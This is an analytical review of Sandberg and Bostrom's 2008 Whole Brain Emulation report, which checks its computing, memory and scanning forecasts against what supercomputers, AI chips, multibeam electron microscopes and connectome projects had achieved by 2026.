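# Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap: its forecasts and how they fared

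## The 2007 Oxford workshop and the report's framework

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed way of copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a model from the scan and run it on a computer. If the model reproduced the brain's internal workings closely enough, it would behave much as the original did. Science fiction writers usually call this uploading.

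In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined what emulating a human brain would require. Their main conclusion was that it should be possible before mid-century if models of neurons' electrical behaviour capture enough detail.

Later writers have continued to draw on the report. Bostrom reused its list of required technologies in his book *Superintelligence*, with a date of very roughly mid-century, according to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014). Maximilian Schons, who led a new survey of the field in 2025, recalls the 2008 paper as "the reference document for this field" on the survey's project page, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Nobody had reviewed the field on that scale for almost 20 years, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human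 brain simulation*.

### The workshop and its first draft

The institute held its workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants. Bruce McCormick and Kenneth Hayworth worked on machines under discussion. McCormick's was a microscope that images tissue while a diamond knife shaves it, and Hayworth's was a Harvard prototype that cuts brain tissue into ultrathin sections and collects them on tape. John Fiala had studied how to reconstruct neurons from electron microscope images. Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas came from nanotechnology, Robin Hanson from economics, and Toby Ord, Rebecca Roache and Nick Shackel from philosophy. The other four were Randal Koene, Todd Huffman, Eugene Leitl and Peter Passaro. Hanson, Leitl, Merkle and Freitas had already written about uploading or the brain's computing capacity, so the group was not a neutral sample of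 scientific opinion.

The participants set aside ethics, personal identity, theories of mind, and the social and economic effects of copyable people. Sandberg and Bostrom reasoned that those debates would go better once people knew more about the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, similarly leaves out ethics, consciousness and whether a personality would survive emulation.

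A white paper circulated before the workshop. Participants suggested additions before, during and after the meeting, and Sandberg and Bostrom combined all of this material into what they called "only a first draft", to be corrected as better information arrived. Carboncopies, which hosts a group now updating the roadmap, describes the 2008 text as a compilation of articles by the participants.

Sandberg and Bostrom turned for a method to Nick Szabo's *Falsifiable design* (2007), a blog post from three months before the workshop. Szabo started from patent law, under which an inventor must describe an invention well enough for another engineer to build it. Nobody can do that for a technology that still depends on undiscovered parts, so Szabo asked only for a description good enough to start a research project. The designer must list the assumptions that no laboratory has tested, map the uncertainties,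 and propose experiments that would either lead towards a working device or show that it probably cannot work. Szabo would treat a design that nobody can test as entertaining science fiction.

Szabo also thought that the demand matters most in biology and chemistry, and much less in software and simple physics, where theory is a better guide. WBE involves both kinds of field, and the report is predictably uneven. Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated computing trends to specific years, but on the neuroscience they mostly named open questions and sketched tests. One of the better tests would use an electron microscope to image a piece of nervous system whose function researchers already know, then see whether anyone can recover that function from the images.

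### What counts as an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by mimicking its low-level operations. They call a model a simulation if it has only some of a system's relevant properties and an emulation if it has all of them. A footnote defines the terms more strictly. Suppose that a system's state *x* changes by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) for an input *I*, and that it produces an output *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system simulates the first if, from a matching start, the same inputs yield the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its own rule of change is also *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. In the Allen Institute's article, Schons contrasts emulation with large language models, which are "in a sense" brain simulators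 but do not replicate the architecture behind the behaviour.

No brain emulation would pass the strict test, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. In a chaotic system, the smallest starting error grows until the emulation behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested the weaker standard that an emulation's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation would do something the original might have done.

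On this definition, one could copy a brain without understanding it as a whole. This would require a database of the brain's parts and their connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of rhythmic activity across the cortex, which may help to bind concepts together. If these rhythms arise from the properties of neurons, a correct model of the neurons will produce them even if nobody knew to include them. But they thought researchers would still need some theory to decide which data matter, and some understanding of higher-level behaviour to tell whether the copy works.

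How well it works is a matter of degree, and Sandberg and Bostrom graded it with a set of success criteria:

- **1a, 1b and 2:** a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that combines them. These are useful products but not yet emulations.
- **3:** a model that shows basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep.
- **4:** a model with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species.
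- **5:** the emulation of an individual, more like the original brain than like any other. Someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise it.
- **6a, 6b and 6c:** an emulation that can fill a social role such as a job, that has conscious experience, or that is the same person as the original.

They confined their analysis to success criteria 1 to 5.

### How much detail

A separate scale grades how finely the model represents the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it from one that Fiala introduced at the workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes what the coarser levels contain and adds more detail.

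| Detail level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whole modules of information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Single neurons that fire spikes, and synapses that change |
| 5 | Electrical state of small compartments within each neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each compartment |
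| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

At detail level 4, a neuron is a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires a spike when the sum passes a threshold, regardless of the cell's shape. Detail level 5 includes the shape, because inputs that meet on one branch of a neuron can combine in ways that a single sum misses. The modeller divides the branches into short compartments and treats each as a small electrical circuit, with the membrane as a capacitor and the ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through, as variable resistances. Detail level 6 adds chemistry. Chemical signals can shift whole networks from one firing pattern to another, and around 200 chemical species take part in changing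 the strength of synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a whole brain emulation whose synapses never changed would resemble a severely confused patient, unable to form new long-term memories.

Levels further down the table need much more computing power but tend to require less understanding, because researchers understand basic mechanics far better than they understand what a brain region computes. Early emulations might therefore have to run in finer detail than later ones, until researchers learned what they could leave out.

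Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the attendees on how much detail an emulation would need. Most favoured detail levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 to 9 might be necessary at first, although a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 to 5. The consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would require a scan that could resolve blocks of 5×5×50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. Fiala expected level 4 to be the minimum for capturing an individual, and level 6 or finer to be the likely requirement. The rest of the report follows from this poll.

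*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a larger survey on a related question, the basis of long-term memory. Of the 312 neuroscientists who responded, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory depends mainly on the pattern and strength of connections rather than on molecular detail, which fits the Oxford majority's view. But most respondents thought that reading a memory out of a preserved brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, which is closer to the view of the two Oxford dissenters. Only 7% to 12% of the people invited replied, and reading a memory is a different task from running a brain, so the result does not overturn the Oxford poll, but it does show that the range of detail levels 4 to 6 was never settled.

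### Scale separation and the case for molecules

The poll rests on an assumption called scale separation, which holds that below some size, one can summarise the fine detail without changing how the brain functions. Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate it with a laser. Huge numbers of atoms inside the laser interact with an oscillating field, but a physicist can predict how the beam behaves from a few large-scale patterns of light and ignore the atoms. In turbulence, by contrast, small eddies feed into large ones with no gap between the scales, and nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating the small eddies.

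WBE depends on scale separation, which means that influences from below some level of detail do not keep altering what happens above it. If brains were like turbulent fluids, they would lack this separation and WBE would fail. A model that left out the lower-level influences would not contain the causes of the brain's behaviour, though it might still be a useful simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the separation might occur at the synapse, where a simple rule could stand in for the chemistry, or between single molecules and their concentrations. They offered no proof, and noted that stimulating one neuron can sway an animal's sensory decision. Sandberg later counted scale separation among the facts that "cannot be predicted beforehand", in a passage that *Sims and Vulnerability* quotes.

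The physicist Richard Jones thinks the break does not exist at any useful scale. Jones's *Your mind will not be uploaded* begins with the processor in a mobile phone. No two of these chips are atomically identical, but engineers can predict their output because they designed the components with sharp thresholds that make small physical differences irrelevant. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect a "digital abstraction layer" in it. The brain's signals also keep changing its hardware by strengthening some synapses and weakening others, and all of this processing depends on proteins that change shape in response to their surroundings. Jones concludes that the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule, and that a faithful model would have to simulate molecules, which no foreseeable computer could do.

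Jones also argues, independently of that conclusion, that a wiring map does not contain the numbers that a model built from neurons and synapses needs for each synapse. These numbers vary between synapses and change with use.

Hanson, one of the Oxford participants, answered in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that evolution does design things, and that its designs have modules and abstractions, as engineered ones do. Bones and lungs are also made of molecules, he argued, yet people build working replacements for body parts without modelling their chemistry. Any device that processes signals must shield them from its other physical details to work reliably, so someone copying it need only find the signals and how each part transforms them. As evidence, Hanson cited the 200,000 people who had artificial ears.

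Hanson is right that an emulation need not model molecules just because the brain is made of them, so Jones's main inference is too quick. But the artificial ear proves less than Hanson wants, because it feeds a known kind of signal into a living brain that can adapt to it, whereas an emulation must recover what learning has stored in one individual's synapses. Jones is still right about the missing numbers, and Sandberg and Bostrom had already conceded the point when they called estimating a model's parameters from images the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan. Only experiments can settle how much detail is enough. Koene, another Oxford participant, is still working on how to run them. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose using a model's performance on functional tests to guide the choice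 of detail.

### Three capabilities and four kinds of claim

Sandberg and Bostrom divided brain emulation into three capabilities. Scanning covers preparing, slicing and imaging the tissue. In interpretation, which they called translation, software builds a model from the images by tracing the cells, finding the synapses and estimating how each part behaves. Simulation runs the model, along with a virtual body and surroundings.

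In this scheme the brain is dead before the scan begins. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that its ongoing activity would be lost, but expected an emulation to lose only its most recent memories. They pointed out that people have recovered from near-drowning in icy water after their brain activity had stopped. Opinion has shifted somewhat. The 2025 report's summary, reprinted in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, puts recording brain activity first among its own three capabilities. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists, whose median estimate was a 40% chance that one could in theory emulate an animal from its preserved brain and general data on its species. The median was 62% if researchers had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells.

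The claims that Sandberg and Bostrom built on this framework are of four kinds, and each needs its own test.

Most of the years in the report are conditional dates rather than forecasts of success. For a given level of detail and budget, Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the earliest year in which enough computing power or memory would become affordable if existing trends held. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues instead asked when an emulation would actually exist, and the median respondent gave even odds of a human one by about 2125. Both answers could be right, since a large enough computer may arrive decades before anyone knows what to run on it. A broken trend or a bad estimate of the computing load would count against a conditional date, but the absence of an emulated human alone does not.

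**Near-term expectations** are ordinary forecasts that can be checked against their dates, and most concern scanning. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an electron microscope with 1,000 beams was achievable within ten years.

**Judgements about bottlenecks** are claims about which capability would hold back the others. Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and funding for large scanning facilities were most likely to slow progress, and saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. Testing these judgements requires looking at where projects actually got stuck.

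The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap lists undated milestones that run from small test cases with known answers, through simple animals and mammals, to a human being. Readers can check which milestones have been reached and whether they came in the expected order, but not whether they came on time.

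## How the report dated emulation from computing trends, and what computers did

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated their conditional dates by comparing the computing power needed to emulate a brain at each level of detail with the power that a fixed budget would buy in each future year. The earliest feasible date for each level is the first year in which that budget would buy enough power. This assumes that Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer hardware, continues unchanged and that the emulation runs in real time.

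FLOPS measures computing speed as the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) per second. At detail level 5, which models the electrical state of small compartments within each neuron, a human brain has about 10^15 compartments. If each compartment takes about 1,000 operations per step and the model runs 10,000 steps per second, the emulation needs 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 FLOPS. Storing ten one-byte variables per compartment takes 10^16 bytes, or 10,000 terabytes. The estimates below are for the three detail levels that most of the Oxford participants favoured, with a budget of $1 million.

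| Detail level | Computing demand (FLOPS) | Year, commodity trend | Year, supercomputer trend | Memory demand (terabytes) | Year, memory trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 8,000 | 2019 |
| 5 | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 10,000 | 2019 |
| 6 | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 1,000,000 | 2029 |

For level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10^19, but they mistakenly print 10^18 and base their dates on it. They warned that the counts were accurate only to an order of magnitude, and estimated that a tenfold error would shift a date by about five years. The choice of detail level affects the dates far more, since the demands range from 10^15 FLOPS at level 3 to 10^43 at level 10.

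### Working through the two formulas

The commodity trend follows the price of ordinary computers:

MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88(*t* − 2007)/5.6)

Here *t* is the year and an MFLOPS is a million FLOPS. The 5.6 is a decade time, the number of years a quantity takes to grow tenfold. It comes from data on instructions per second, and the 0.88 adjusts for floating-point speed having grown a little more slowly. Dividing 5.6 by 0.88 gives a decade time of 6.4 years for floating-point speed.

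For level 4, $1 million must buy 10^18 FLOPS, or 10^6 MFLOPS per dollar. That is about 429,000 (10^5.63) times the 2007 figure of 2.33 MFLOPS per dollar. Multiplying 5.63 by 5.6/0.88 gives 35.8 years, which puts the date in late 2042, as printed. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the 5.6 could be anything from 3.5 to 8.7, which would put the date between 2029 and 2062.

The supercomputer trend starts from Roadrunner, the fastest machine in the world in June 2008, which delivered 1.026 petaflops (10^15 FLOPS) for about $100 million:

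MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((*t* − 2008)/3.7)

A dollar must again buy 10^6 MFLOPS, which is 10^4.99 times the starting value. At 3.7 years per tenfold increase, that takes 18.5 years, which gives a date of 2026, but the report gives 2019.

The printed dates match a calculation that starts from Roadrunner's total power instead of its power per dollar. Reaching 10^18 FLOPS then requires growth by a factor of 10^2.99, which takes 11.1 years and gives the printed date of 2019. The same method reproduces every date in the column, from level 3 to level 10. The column is headed "$1 million", but its dates are therefore for a machine of about $100 million. Sandberg and Bostrom compounded the error by telling readers to subtract 11.1 years for a $1 billion project. This would have put a $1 billion exaflop machine (10^18 FLOPS) in 2008, when an exaflop at Roadrunner's price would have cost nearly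 $100 billion.

On this recalculation, the supercomputer dates for $1 million become 2026 for level 4, 2041 for level 5 and 2052 for level 6.

The printed date of 2033 for level 5 comfortably supported the report's main conclusion, that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if that level is enough. The corrected date of 2041 still supports it, with half the margin. The commodity trend supports it only for a well-funded project. A budget of $1 billion brings the date forward by 19 years, from 2068 to 2049. For animals, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the computing load scales with the number of synapses. A rat has 0.26% as many synapses as a human, which brings the dates forward by 10 to 16 years, and a mouse has 0.1%, which brings them forward by 11 to 19 years. They therefore claimed that emulating simple mammals would be possible one to two decades before emulating humans.

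The supercomputer formula has another weakness, which correcting the budget would not fix. Its decade time of 3.7 years comes from the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the fastest supercomputers, and measures how fast their total computing power grew. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that the ranking does not include prices, and they thought much of the rapid growth came from an increase in the number of processors per machine. A machine with more processors usually costs more, so computing power per dollar must have grown more slowly than computing power.

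### Supercomputers against the trend

The printed column actually tracks the power of one leading machine, so its level 4 date amounts to a forecast that an exaflop machine would exist in 2019. The first in the official ranking was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in May 2022, three years late. It reached 1.102 exaflops, according to TOP500's *ORNL’s Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022). Chinese machines may have reached an exaflop earlier, but their owners never submitted them to the ranking, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD-Powered Frontier Supercomputer Breaks the Exascale Barrier, Now Fastest in the World* mentions doubts about whether they did so in 64-bit arithmetic.

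The number of bits in each number matters in all these comparisons, because processors can handle shorter numbers faster but less accurately. The TOP500 ranks machines by Linpack, a test that solves a large system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Roadrunner's 1.026 petaflops was also a Linpack score.

A three-year delay on an 11-year forecast is a respectable result, but growth then fell well below the trend. Extended to 2026, the 2008 trend implies a leading machine of about 75 exaflops. The actual leader in November 2026 is LineShine, in Shenzhen, with 2.198 exaflops (TOP500, 2026), about one thirty-fourth of the implied figure. Doubling Frontier's score took four years, rather than the 13 months it would have taken on the 2008 trend.

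Sandberg and Bostrom also gave a formula for the speed of the 500th machine in the ranking, reasoning that a large research project could surely get one that powerful. The formula implies about 350 petaflops in 2026, more than 100 times the actual figure of 2.857 petaflops reported by 翁 (2026) in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*.

### What a dollar buys

For 2026, the commodity formula implies 2.3 GFLOPS (billion FLOPS) per dollar and the supercomputer formula implies 750. Real hardware falls between the two, and where it falls depends on the numerical precision.

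| Hardware | Precision | GFLOPS per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Complete supercomputer, 2024 | 64-bit, measured | about 3 |
| Leading consumer graphics card, 2022 | 32-bit, theoretical peak | over 50 |
| Average AI chip sold, late 2025 | 16-bit, theoretical peak | about 88 |
| Google's TPU v6e chip, at cost to Google | 16-bit, theoretical peak | about 225 |

The first row combines El Capitan's 1.74 exaflops with a typical supercomputer cost of $600 million, both figures from Zanichelli and colleagues. By this measure, the commodity formula did well. Supercomputer power per dollar has grown tenfold about every 6.7 years since Roadrunner, close to the commodity rate of 6.4 years and far from 3.7.

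Graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, have delivered far more computing per dollar than the commodity formula predicted. In a chart by Steven Ponce, the best card of 2008 delivers about 0.5 GFLOPS per dollar, roughly 150 times what the formula gives for that year, and the best card of 2022 delivers over 50. *GPU computational performance per dollar* (Our World in Data, 2025) explains that these are 32-bit figures and count only the purchase price. A hundredfold gain in 14 years is a tenfold gain every seven years, slightly slower than the formula's rate, so GPUs beat the formula because they started well ahead of it. Sandberg and Bostrom had seen the possibility, writing in a footnote that running an emulation on cheap graphics hardware could gain several orders of magnitude.

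The last two rows come from the research group Epoch AI, which multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. The table's figures are Epoch AI's divided by 16. Epoch AI also found that AI chips' performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, a decade time of 5.8 years. Over a longer period, GPU performance per dollar doubled roughly every 2.5 years, a decade time of 8.3 years, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025).

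At these rates, if 16-bit arithmetic is good enough and the chips run at their theoretical peak, the earliest feasible date on a $1 million budget is between about 2032 and 2035 for level 4, and between about 2055 and 2068 for level 5. A $1 billion budget brings level 5 forward to between 2038 and 2043. The mid-century conclusion therefore still holds for a very large project but not for a $1 million one, as the commodity column also implied in 2008.

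Real brain models run far below their hardware's theoretical peak speed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a spiking model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that ran on LineShine. The team built its wiring from magnetic resonance images rather than a synapse-by-synapse scan, so it is a human-scale simulation, not an emulation. The model sustained 24.44 petaflops, about 1% of the processors' combined peak of about 2.2 exaflops. Most of a spiking model's work is sending small messages between distant neurons, and the processors sit idle while the messages travel.

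### Memory

Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory per dollar had grown tenfold every 4.8 years, and concluded that storing an emulation would be easier than running it. Their 2019 date for level 4 assumes that $1 million would buy 8,000 terabytes of memory, or 12.5 cents per gigabyte. At that price, the 8 gigabytes in a cheap laptop would cost a dollar. The trend implies a price of 0.4 cents per gigabyte by 2026.

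Memory prices never fell close to the 2008 trend. LineShine has 22,680 nodes, each with 576 gigabytes of memory according to Feng and colleagues, for a total of about 13 petabytes (13,000 terabytes). On the 2008 trend, that memory would cost about $57,000 in 2026, or $2.50 per node. El Capitan, five years after the 2019 date, had 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, less than $1 million would have bought by then on the same trend. The largest machines can now hold a level 5 model, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected, but only at the price of a national supercomputer.

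Memory has also fallen behind processing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that processing power grew about 42,400-fold between Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and El Capitan, while memory capacity grew only 540-fold. Data transfer speeds have lagged too. Every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Sandberg and Bostrom had already noted in 2008 that memory was growing much faster than the speed of access to it, and suggested that emulations might need many small processors, each with its own memory.

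### Why the trends diverged

Heat explains much of the slowdown. For decades, engineers could shrink transistors and make them faster without raising the power that each square millimetre of chip consumed. That stopped in the mid-2000s, just as the report's data ended. Engineers kept making supercomputers faster for a while by adding processors, but each processor needs electricity and cooling. Frontier performs about 52 GFLOPS per watt, and at that efficiency the 75-exaflop machine implied for 2026 would draw 1.4 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor. The report's formulas did not account for such constraints, although Sandberg and Bostrom had cautioned that growth in parallelism might soon conflict with limits on energy, cooling and space. They also cited a 2004 study's prediction that heat would become the main obstacle, though only after another 10 to 20 years.

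The rest is largely due to spending shifting to AI. Only 27 machines in the November 2026 TOP500 are new, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. The organisers, as 翁 reports, attribute this to new hardware increasingly going into AI clusters. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, likewise describes traditional supercomputers as a lower priority while large cloud companies buy for AI. Most of these clusters never appear in the ranking, so the TOP500 now understates how much computing power exists.

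AI companies also wanted chips suited to neural networks, which tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so chip designers devoted more of each processor to calculating with fewer bits. Frontier reached 1.102 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic and 6.86 on a mixed-precision test, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022). Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips assembled by xAI, could in theory exceed 100 exaflops at 16 bits. That is more than the 75 implied for 2026, but at Epoch AI's 2024 price of $28,000 per chip, the chips alone would have cost $2.8 billion, compared with about $100 million for Roadrunner.

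Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in use worldwide are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, with a combined peak of about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOPS at 16-bit precision. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that emulating one human brain in real time at detail level 5 requires 10^22 FLOPS. That is about two thirds of the chips' combined peak, and the chips would have to work as a single machine.

Whether any of this held emulation back is a separate matter, since a project without a usable scan has nothing to run.

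### Sandberg's 2014 model

The 2008 dates cover only hardware. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 random futures to estimate when an emulation might arrive. In each future, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is met.

- **Hardware:** the model draws a detail level, centred on detailed electrophysiology, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then finds when that budget buys enough computing power, using an S-shaped curve fitted to a random resampling of past price data.
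- **Scanning:** serious work begins at a random time within 30 years and takes about a decade, give or take a decade.
- **Neuroscience:** learning to turn a scan into a working model starts at the same time as the scanning work, with a much wider spread of 30 years.

Sandberg warned that the model largely recombines his own guesses. The first version put the median arrival at 2059, with a quarter of arrivals before 2047 and three quarters before 2074. A revision with different price data moved all three dates back by five or six years. All of these dates cover only the futures in which emulation arrives, and in many it never does.

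| Version | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First data set, S-shaped curve | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% of futures |
| Revised data set, S-shaped curve | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% of futures |
| Pure exponential curve | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | none |

Robin Hanson, reviewing the first version on the blog Overcoming Bias, objected to the S-shaped curve, in which the cost of computing falls to a floor by about 2040 and stays there. Hanson accepted that physical limits exist and that progress may slow, but found it "crazy implausible" that artificial computing would stop getting cheaper while it still cost far more than the brain's own machinery, which is unlikely to be near the optimum. Hanson was also troubled by the fixed ceiling on budgets, because it implies that economic growth stops.

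The objection is right about the last column. The 51% chance that hardware never suffices reflects the shape of the curve more than anything known about computers, and it fell to 20% when Sandberg changed the data. But removing the floor does not make the forecast earlier. Sandberg's later version includes a pure exponential with no floor, and its median is 2115, half a century later than the S-shaped curve's. An exponential has to fit the whole history of computing, including the slow decades, with one growth rate, so it misses the faster progress after 2000 that the S-shaped curve captures before it flattens.

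## Scanning brains and reading the scans: what was expected and what was achieved

To scan a brain, researchers first fix it with chemicals to preserve its structure. They then stain its membranes with heavy metals, set it in plastic resin and image it in layers a few tens of nanometres thick. They use electron microscopes because light microscopes cannot normally separate details closer than about 200 nanometres, which is too coarse for the thinnest nerve fibres. A scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam across a surface point by point, while a transmission electron microscope sends electrons through a thin section and images the whole field at once.

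Some machines image the top of the block, then shave it off or burn it away with an ion beam to expose the next layer. This is reliable, but it destroys each layer, so there is only one chance to image it. The alternative is to cut sections with a diamond knife and keep them. In 2008 technicians collected these sections by hand, scooping each one out of a water bath with an eyelash. Hayworth's Harvard prototype, the ATLUM, collected them on a long tape so that researchers could store the sections, stain them again and re-image them.

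### The imaging arithmetic

As an example, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how long it would take to scan a circuit in the visual cortex of a cat or monkey, spread through about 10 cubic millimetres of tissue. At the workshop's resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres, that block contains 8 × 10^15 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). The block-face machines of 2008 recorded only about 100,000 voxels per second, because tissue still in the block takes only a light stain. One machine would need about 2,500 years, which Sandberg and Bostrom gave as "on the order of 2,000". ATLUM sections take a heavier stain, which allowed a million voxels per second and cut the time to about 250 years, or 200 in their rounding.

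They proposed to shorten this by imaging selectively. An ATLUM could slice the block in about three months. Researchers would then image the whole block at low resolution in a few days, pick out a neuron and follow its branches at full resolution. If that meant imaging only a thousandth of the block, the imaging would take three months instead of 250 years.

For a whole human brain, they assumed that a tenth of its 1.1 × 10^21 voxels would need full resolution, and that 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each would share the work:

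1.1 × 10^20 voxels ÷ (1,000 × 1,000 × 10^6 voxels per second) = 1.1 × 10^8 seconds, or 3.5 years

Another 1,000 machines, each cutting ten times faster than the ATLUM did, would slice the brain in about the same time. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate depends heavily on selective imaging. Imaging the whole brain at full resolution would take the microscopes 35 years.

### Multibeam microscopes

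No 1,000-beam microscope existed in 2008, but Sandberg and Bostrom expected one within ten years. They assumed that each beam would record a million pixels per second, as single-beam machines already did. They were optimistic because the chip industry was developing machines with hundreds or thousands of electron beams to draw circuits on silicon, and they expected that converting such a machine into a microscope would be straightforward.

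The first commercial multibeam microscope, with 61 or 91 beams, went on sale in 2015, according to *How innovations in methodology offer new prospects for volume electron microscopy*. A rival design has 64. At the forecast's ten-year mark, Eberle and Zeidler (2018), in *Multi-Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy for High-Throughput Imaging in Connectomics Research*, described volumes of around a cubic millimetre as "now within reach". Both worked for Zeiss, which makes the 61-beam machine.

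The forecast for the number of beams was wrong by a factor of more than ten. But scanning time depends on the total speed of all the beams, and individual beams became much faster than Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. The measured speeds below come from *Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy* (Zheng, Own and colleagues, 2024).

| Machine | Beams | Pixels per second per beam | Pixels per second in total |
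|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2018 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 91-beam machine, in bursts | 91 | 20 million | 1.8 billion |
| 61-beam machine, averaged over a large dataset | 61 | 3 million | 0.19 billion |

The burst speed exceeds the forecast, but no microscope can sustain that speed, because it must also move the sample, refocus and stop for maintenance. The average speed is about a fifth of the forecast. It is the fairer comparison, because the 3.5-year calculation assumes that the microscopes never stop. At the average speed, 1,000 microscopes would need 18 years to scan the selected tenth of a human brain.

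Sandberg and Bostrom had ruled out transmission microscopes for large volumes because nobody had automated the collection of their fragile sections. They suggested, in a parenthesis, that an ATLUM-like machine might collect sections on a tape with ready-made slots. Engineers later built such a machine, and the Allen Institute used this kind of tape to image a cubic millimetre in six months with six transmission microscopes. Zheng and colleagues, including the Oxford participant Randal Koene, then tripled the speed by steering the beam to nine neighbouring spots before each movement of the sample. Their microscope averages 0.3 billion pixels per second, faster than the 61-beam machine.

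Sandberg and Bostrom's 5-nanometre resolution may also have been finer than tracing neurons requires. Zheng and colleagues report that software can trace neurons well in images reduced to 8 or 16 nanometres per pixel. At 16 nanometres, a section has about a tenth as many pixels as at 5, as large a reduction as Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to get from selective imaging. Finding and measuring synapses may still need the finer images.

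### The connectomes that arrived

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. In 2008 the only complete one belonged to *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that researchers could use the ATLUM or McCormick's knife-edge microscope to produce a detailed connectome of the brain "in the very near future". It would include the exact connections of cortical minicolumns, which are narrow vertical groups of neurons.

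McCormick's microscope could not have done this alone, because its resolution was 300 nanometres and Sandberg and Bostrom put the requirement at about 5. The forecast is otherwise hard to score, because it has no date and does not specify how much of the brain the map should cover. If a piece of cortex large enough to contain many minicolumns counts, the forecast came true about 17 years later, but as of December 2026 nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain.

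| Tissue | Published | Volume (cubic millimetres) | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult female fly brain | October 2024 | under 0.1 | 139,255 |
| Mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | April 2025 | 1 | over 200,000 cells, including non-neurons |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | 0.082 | about 166,700 |

The piece of cortex came from MICrONS, a project funded by the US intelligence community's research agency. Researchers recorded activity in a live mouse's visual cortex, then cut the same tissue into more than 25,000 sections. Lab Manager reports that the reconstruction contains 523 million synapses and four kilometres of axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output. It is the closest anyone has come to the visual cortex experiment that Sandberg and Bostrom outlined, though its volume is a tenth of the one they described. Proofreaders have corrected only some of its cells, so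 it is not a finished connectome.

The finished brain maps are of flies. FlyWire, a project based at Princeton, published its map of a female fly's brain after five years of proofreading. The project began with 21 million electron microscope images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

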